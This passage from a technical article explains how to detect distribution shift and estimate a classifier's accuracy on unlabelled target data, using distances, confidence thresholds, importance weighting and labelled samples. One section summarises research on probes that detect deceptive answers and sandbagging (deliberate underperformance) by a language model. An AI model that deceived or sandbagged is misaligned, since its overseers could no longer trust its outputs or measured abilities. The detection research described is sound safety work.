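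Testing in the full feature space would have detected the shift in the second deployment, which was not visible in the plot. Suppose several domain classifiers, given all ten features and thousands of points, reach at most 52% accuracy on held-out data. If the analyst assumes that no domain classifier could do better, the total variation distance between source and target is at most 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 0.04. Under covariate shift, the original classifier's accuracy on the target is then within four percentage points of its accuracy on the source.

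This assumption is safer when similar inputs usually have similar labels. In the example of the odd and even points, the label changed at every step along the line, so a test that compared neighbourhoods would have missed a difference that affected every prediction. For most images, though, a small change leaves the label the same. A slightly darker X-ray of a healthy lung, for example, still shows a healthy lung.

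Target inputs that lie where the source has no data need separate treatment. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) considers a system that may decline to classify some inputs, and asks when anyone could guarantee its performance without target labels. The source contains no labels from the uncovered region, so a world where the classifier is right there and a world where it is wrong there produce identical data. The paper derives the largest share of target inputs that can lie in such a region before a guarantee becomes impossible. If the classifier makes no errors elsewhere, the limit is

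1 − (1 − permitted error rate) × share of inputs the system must classify

If a system must classify at least 80% of target inputs, with errors on at most 5% of those it classifies, it can misclassify or leave unclassified at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24% of all target inputs. If it must classify every input, the limit falls to 5%.

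## Measuring or estimating accuracy on the target

The distance between training and target inputs guarantees little about accuracy on the target, but it might still predict accuracy well for the shifts that usually occur. Researchers have tested this by running a classifier on many labelled datasets, measuring each one's distance from the training data, and checking whether accuracy falls as the distance grows.

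### How closely distance has tracked accuracy

In an early test, Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of two sets of embeddings:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the mean goes from 50 to 70 and the standard deviation from 10 to 20, the distance is 400 + 100 = 500.

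They made thousands of labelled datasets by altering existing ones. For digits, they took the MNIST test images, replaced the background with a patch of a random photograph, and applied three of six changes, such as rotation or a different brightness. This gave 3,000 versions, all with the original labels. They made another 1,600 versions from photographs of 12 kinds of object. In both cases, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91. (A value of −1 would mean that sorting the versions by distance puts them in exactly the reverse order of accuracy.)

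They then fitted a straight line to the altered versions and used it to predict accuracy on five real datasets:

| Dataset | Actual accuracy | Predicted from distance |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 26.3% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% |
| Pascal (objects) | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Caltech (objects) | 93.4% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet (objects) | 88.8% | 83.2% |

Caltech is far from the training photographs because its objects stand out against simple backgrounds, which also makes them easy to recognise. The line therefore predicted a low accuracy for Caltech, although the classifier did best on it. A neural network given the distance, the means and a summary of the covariances predicted accuracy to within about four points on all five datasets.

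Later distance measures tracked accuracy even more closely on artificially altered datasets. In *A Bag-of-Prototypes Representation for Dataset-Level Applications*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2023) grouped the training embeddings into clusters, calculated the share of each new dataset that fell into each cluster, and compared the resulting histogram with the training set's. Across datasets with artificial blur, noise and weather effects, the rank correlation between this distance and accuracy was stronger than −0.98.

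### Why a fitted relation may not carry over

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a relation learned from artificial shifts would also hold for natural ones. They used a range of networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The natural shifts included a newly collected version of ImageNet, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

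They compared distances with measures based on confidence, which is the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any label. One was average confidence, used directly as an estimate of accuracy. Another, the difference of confidences, is the fall in average confidence from source to target. For this measure and for the distances, they fitted a line on one group of artificial changes. The table shows the average errors, in percentage points:

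| Method | Other artificial changes | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 33 | 23 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | above 9.2 |
| MMD | below 7.6 | 10 |
| Domain classifier | below 7.6 | no significant improvement on 23 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The Fréchet distance tied for the best result on artificial shifts, but average confidence, which needs no fitting, did better on natural ones. Measures based on a domain classifier were hardly better than assuming nothing had changed.

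Within one family of shifts, the same cause often affects both distance and accuracy. Stronger blur moves the embeddings further and also removes more of the detail the classifier needs, so a line relating distance to accuracy, fitted on some blurred images, can predict accuracy on others. In another family, the line may have a different slope, or distance may not predict accuracy at all. In the earlier ten-feature example, moving the irrelevant feature gives a Fréchet distance of 400 and does not reduce accuracy. Gathering the relevant feature around zero gives a distance of only 3.9 but lowers accuracy by about 30 points.

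Lines fitted to confidence have the same weakness. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) fitted a line for the difference of confidences on images from the subgroups that a network had trained on. They then applied it to new subgroups of the same classes, as if a network had learned "dog" from some breeds and was tested on others. On a dataset of living things, the fitted line cut the average error in estimated accuracy from 24.4 points to 13.3, but a method with no fitted line had an error of 10.2 points.

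Distances also vary from sample to sample. In *Radio Galaxy Zoo*, Slijepcevic, Scaife and colleagues (2022) found that the Fréchet distance between labelled and unlabelled galaxy images could partly predict a model's performance. But with about 1,000 labelled images, the distance varied too much to replace training and testing the model. The variation is worse in a high-dimensional embedding, because chance differences between the sample means add up over all the features.

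By 2026, researchers relied less on input distances to estimate accuracy. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a new estimator with nine others, none of which was a regression on Fréchet distance or MMD. Nearly all the methods they compared use the classifier's own predictions. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) observe that engineers still monitor changes in the inputs as a substitute for accuracy, although earlier studies found only a weak correlation between the two.

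### Deception probes and directions of high variance

A PCA plot fitted to the source data shows the directions in which that data varies most. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether a classifier that uses such directions still works on other data. Their classifiers were probes, simple models trained on a language model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). The probes used logistic regression to distinguish honest from deceptive answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

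The source dataset contained role-playing scenarios. Yoo and Skapars report AUC, not accuracy, on the three target datasets. A probe trained on all the source activations had an AUC of 0.874 on Insider Trading Confirm, 0.706 on Insider Trading Report and 0.606 on Sandbagging (performing badly on purpose).

They then kept only the top 100 principal components of the source activations. Probes trained on target labels using only those components scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the components contained enough information to detect deception in all three datasets. The source-trained probe had apparently relied on the wrong combination of them.

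To look for better combinations, they added one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved a source-trained probe's score on labelled target data. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to raise the AUC to 0.929 on Insider Trading Report and 0.832 on Sandbagging. The same number of components chosen by source variance did as well on Insider Trading Confirm, the easiest target, but much worse on the other two. Choosing the components that a source-trained probe weighted most heavily was no better than using all the activations.

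That selection requires target labels. As a substitute, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the source answers at both ends of each component and judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. The 19 components it rated highest gave an AUC of 0.881 on Insider Trading Report but only 0.662 on Sandbagging.

The study covers one language model and one source dataset, so the figures may not generalise. But source variance was a poor guide to which directions would transfer, even with more than a dozen components, and a plot of only the first two components is likely to be a worse one. Honest and deceptive answers that separate on such a plot in the source data may not separate along the same axes in the target data.

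### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a way to estimate accuracy that needs labelled source data and unlabelled target data, but no collection of altered datasets:

1. Run the classifier on labelled source inputs that it did not train on, and record its accuracy and its confidence in each prediction.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of these inputs with confidence above it equals the accuracy.
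3. Run the classifier on the target inputs.
4. Take the share of target inputs above the same threshold as the estimated accuracy.

Suppose the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 source inputs right, and its confidence is above 0.72 on 900 of the 1,000. If its confidence is above 0.72 on 1,560 of 2,000 target inputs, its estimated target accuracy is 78%. The inputs above the threshold need not be the ones the classifier gets right, but the method assumes that the number above the threshold still matches the number of correct predictions in the target data.

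In Garg and colleagues' experiments, estimates of target accuracy were often close to the true value. On natural variants of ImageNet, estimates using the better of two confidence scores were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the difference of confidences. But on four datasets with new subgroups, the average errors with the same score ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

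The method can also fail under pure covariate shift. Suppose the classifier in the ten-feature example reports the true probability that it is right. When the relevant feature's values cluster around zero, only about 41% of target inputs have confidence above the threshold, so the method estimates 41% accuracy when the actual accuracy is 67%. Average confidence gives the correct 67%, because the classifier's probabilities remain accurate when only the mix of inputs changes. However, neural networks are often overconfident, and average confidence then overestimates their accuracy. Neither estimate changes if the labels reverse.

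### Importance weighting

Importance weighting uses the covariate shift assumption directly. If P(y|x) has not changed, the classifier is as likely to be right about a given input as before, so the source data already contain the information needed. They only have the wrong mix of inputs. The procedure corrects the mix:

1. Estimate the density ratio w(x) = q(x) / p(x), where p and q are the source and target densities. A domain classifier trained on equal numbers can supply it. If it gives an input an 80% chance of being from the target, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.
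2. Run the original classifier on labelled source inputs that it did not train on.
3. Give each error its input's weight, add up the weights of the errors, and divide by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose 80% of source patients are young and 20% are old, and the classifier's error rate is 5% on young patients and 20% on old ones. Its overall error rate on the source is 8%. If half of the target patients are old, each young source patient gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each old one gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error rate is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 2.5 = 12.5%, so the estimated accuracy on the target is 87.5%.

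The estimate becomes unstable when a few inputs carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Since the weights average 1 over the source distribution, this is roughly the number of source inputs divided by the mean squared weight. If one normally distributed feature moves by δ standard deviations and nothing else changes, the weight of an input z standard deviations above the source mean is exp(δz − δ²/2). The mean squared weight is then exp(δ²):

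| Shift in standard deviations | Mean squared weight | What 1,000 source inputs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 780 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 370 |
| 2 | 55 | 18 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 8.9 million | 0.0001 |

For a shift of four standard deviations, the mean squared weight is e¹⁶. Half of the target inputs lie more than four standard deviations above the source mean, but only about one source input in 32,000 does, so a source sample of 1,000 will probably contain no inputs in that region. The effective sample size calculated from such a sample can still look tolerable, because the sample lacks the inputs with enormous weights and the formula never gives less than 1.

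In the ten-feature example, this is the shift in the irrelevant feature. Accuracy has not dropped, despite the separation in the plot, but the separation does show that weighting on all the features will not work. An analyst who knew that the feature was irrelevant could leave it out of the weighting. All the weights would then be 1, and the estimate would be as precise as the original source accuracy.

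Overlap in a plot does not show that weighting will work well. In that example, the plot shows no change when the relevant feature is concentrated around zero, but the mean squared weight is about 20, so 1,000 source inputs have an effective sample size of only about 50.

One way to avoid irrelevant features is to weight only by the classifier's confidence, as Garg and colleagues did in their comparison. This assumes that inputs with the same confidence are equally likely to be classified correctly in the source and the target. This assumption replaces the covariate shift assumption with a similar one that conditions only on the confidence instead of the whole input.

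Leest and colleagues show what happens when P(y|x) does change. Their example model predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel, and they score it by F1, which accounts for both missed cancellations and false alarms. In one simulation, more customers rarely used the service. In another, a database fault replaced the activity records of half the customers with zeros. Both changes reduced the recorded activity.

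| Method | Error in F1 when behaviour changed | Error in F1 after the database fault |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Importance weighting | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Optimal transport | 0.41 | 0.05 |

In the source data, customers with zero activity really were inactive and often cancelled. After the fault, many customers with recorded zeros were as active as before. Weighting treated them as likely to cancel, and its estimate was worse than assuming no change. Optimal transport matched each new record to an old one and kept the old label, which suits a recording fault but not a real change in behaviour. A two-colour plot of recorded activity could look much the same in both cases, so the analyst would have to check the database to tell them apart.

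### How the estimators compare in 2026

Li and colleagues tested estimators on 18 groups of image shifts, with several networks at different stages of training. Their own method combines the classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions. It gives more weight to whichever model is more confident, measures how well the classifier agrees with the combined prediction, and then applies a threshold as in Garg and colleagues' method. The errors in the table are in percentage points:

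| Method | Average error | Range over the 18 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 13.8 | 3.7–23.6 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 | 2.0–22.4 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 2.0–22.1 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.5 | 2.5–19.5 |
| Thresholded optimal transport on predictions | 6.7 | 1.9–13.8 |
| Combination with CLIP | 6.5 | 2.1–12.4 |

The combination with CLIP had the lowest error in only some of the groups. Rankings can also reverse between studies. For shifts starting from MNIST, Li and colleagues report an error of 2.0 points for the difference of confidences and 10.3 for thresholded confidence, while Garg and colleagues had found 14.6 and 2.4. The two studies used different networks, which may explain the reversal, but someone with unlabelled data and a third network would not know which result to expect.

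### What unlabelled data cannot identify

Some of this uncertainty would remain even with unlimited unlabelled data. Garg and colleagues prove that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if the assumptions about the shift also determine P(y|x) in the target. Different assumptions can therefore give different accuracy estimates from the same data.

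For example, suppose half of the source patients are diseased, and a shadow appears on 80% of diseased patients' X-rays and 10% of healthy patients' X-rays. A classifier that calls every patient with a shadow diseased is right 85% of the time. At the target hospital, 17% of X-rays show the shadow, compared with 45% at the source:

- Under label shift, the shadow is as common within each class as before, so 10% of target patients must be diseased. Accuracy is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 90% = 89%.
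- Under covariate shift, a patient with a shadow still has an 89% chance of disease, and a patient without one still has an 82% chance of being healthy. Accuracy is 0.17 × 89% + 0.83 × 82%, or about 83%.

One assumption implies that accuracy has risen by four points, and the other that it has fallen by two. The X-rays alone are not enough to determine which assumption is right. If P(y|x) can change in any way, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

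*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* proves a related result for classifiers that may return several plausible labels. Suppose a hospital wants the returned set to contain the true label for at least 90% of the patients in each class. The classifier might score the X-rays of all diseased patients in the target as likely disease, or it might score some of them as unlikely disease. The source data and target X-rays could be exactly the same in both cases.

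The sets must include "diseased" for more patients in the second case than in the first. A method without target labels cannot distinguish the cases, so to be reliable in both, it must return needlessly large sets in one. The result applies when inputs and labels can change together without restriction, so it does not rule out guarantees under covariate shift or label shift.

### Labelling a random sample of the target

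The direct way to measure accuracy is to draw target inputs at random, label them and count the correct predictions. If the classifier labels 170 of 200 inputs correctly, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 80% to 90%. This method requires no assumption about the type of shift.

The precision of the accuracy estimate depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the size of the target set. At 85% accuracy, 50 labels give a confidence interval of about ±10 points, 200 give ±5 and 800 give ±2.5.

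Labeling a small random sample of target examples compares well with the label-free methods. An accuracy estimate from such a sample is off by about 0.8 standard errors on average. The combination with CLIP has an average error of 6.5 points, which is about what 20 labeled examples would give at 85% accuracy, or 37 at 50% accuracy. This comparison is rough because the 6.5 points is an average over very different datasets. Thresholded confidence did about as well as 2,000 labels would have on the natural ImageNet variants, but only about as well as five on the hardest of the new subgroups.

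The interval is valid only if the sample represents the target. The analyst should sample from all the inputs the classifier will be used on, including blurred or unusual ones that are hard to label. As with the plots, sampling people is better than sampling separate records. The labels should also follow the target's criteria. If the source hospital's radiologists label the sample by their own criteria, the accuracy estimate will not reflect any difference between those criteria and the target's.

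An estimate of the accuracy gap also has to allow for error in the source accuracy. If the source accuracy is 92% on 1,000 inputs, the gap is 7 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 12. The gap is probably real, but 200 labels are too few to tell whether it is minor or serious.

Measuring accuracy within a rare class takes many more labels. If 5% of target patients are diseased, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten diseased patients. If the classifier detects eight of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. Similarly, the labelling procedure in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* needs at least 57 labelled target inputs per class to set useful thresholds for all of ten classes, with 90% coverage in each and 95% confidence overall.

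### Using a projection to choose extra inputs

A projection can help the analyst decide where to spend additional labels. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 target inputs form an island on a t-SNE map with almost no source points nearby. A random sample of 200 would contain about 20 inputs from the island, which is too few to judge the classifier there. The analyst can label another 80, drawn at random from the island, with results such as these:

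| Region | Target inputs | Labelled | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everywhere else | 9,000 | 180 | 171 | 95% |

Simply pooling the labels gives 231 correct out of 280, or 82.5%. This is too low, because the island makes up 36% of the labelled sample but only 10% of the target. Weighting each region by its share of the target gives

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 95% = 91.5%

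Equivalently, each labelled input gets a weight equal to the number of target inputs it represents, which is 10 on the island and 50 elsewhere. These weights are safer than importance weights because the analyst chose the sampling rates and so knows them exactly.

The extra labels mainly improve the estimate for the island, whose 95% interval shrinks from about ±21 points with 20 labels to ±10 with 100. The overall interval is ±3.0 points, only slightly narrower than the ±3.3 from a simple random sample of 280. If only overall accuracy matters, the analyst may as well sample at random.

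The map can distort the data badly without biasing the weighted estimate. If the island is an artefact, the classifier will probably be about as accurate there as elsewhere, and the analyst will have wasted some labels. But the analyst should draw the boundaries before looking at the labels, choose inputs at random within each region, and label some inputs in every region. That includes regions where source and target overlap, because the classifier may be wrong there too, for instance if the labelling rule has changed.
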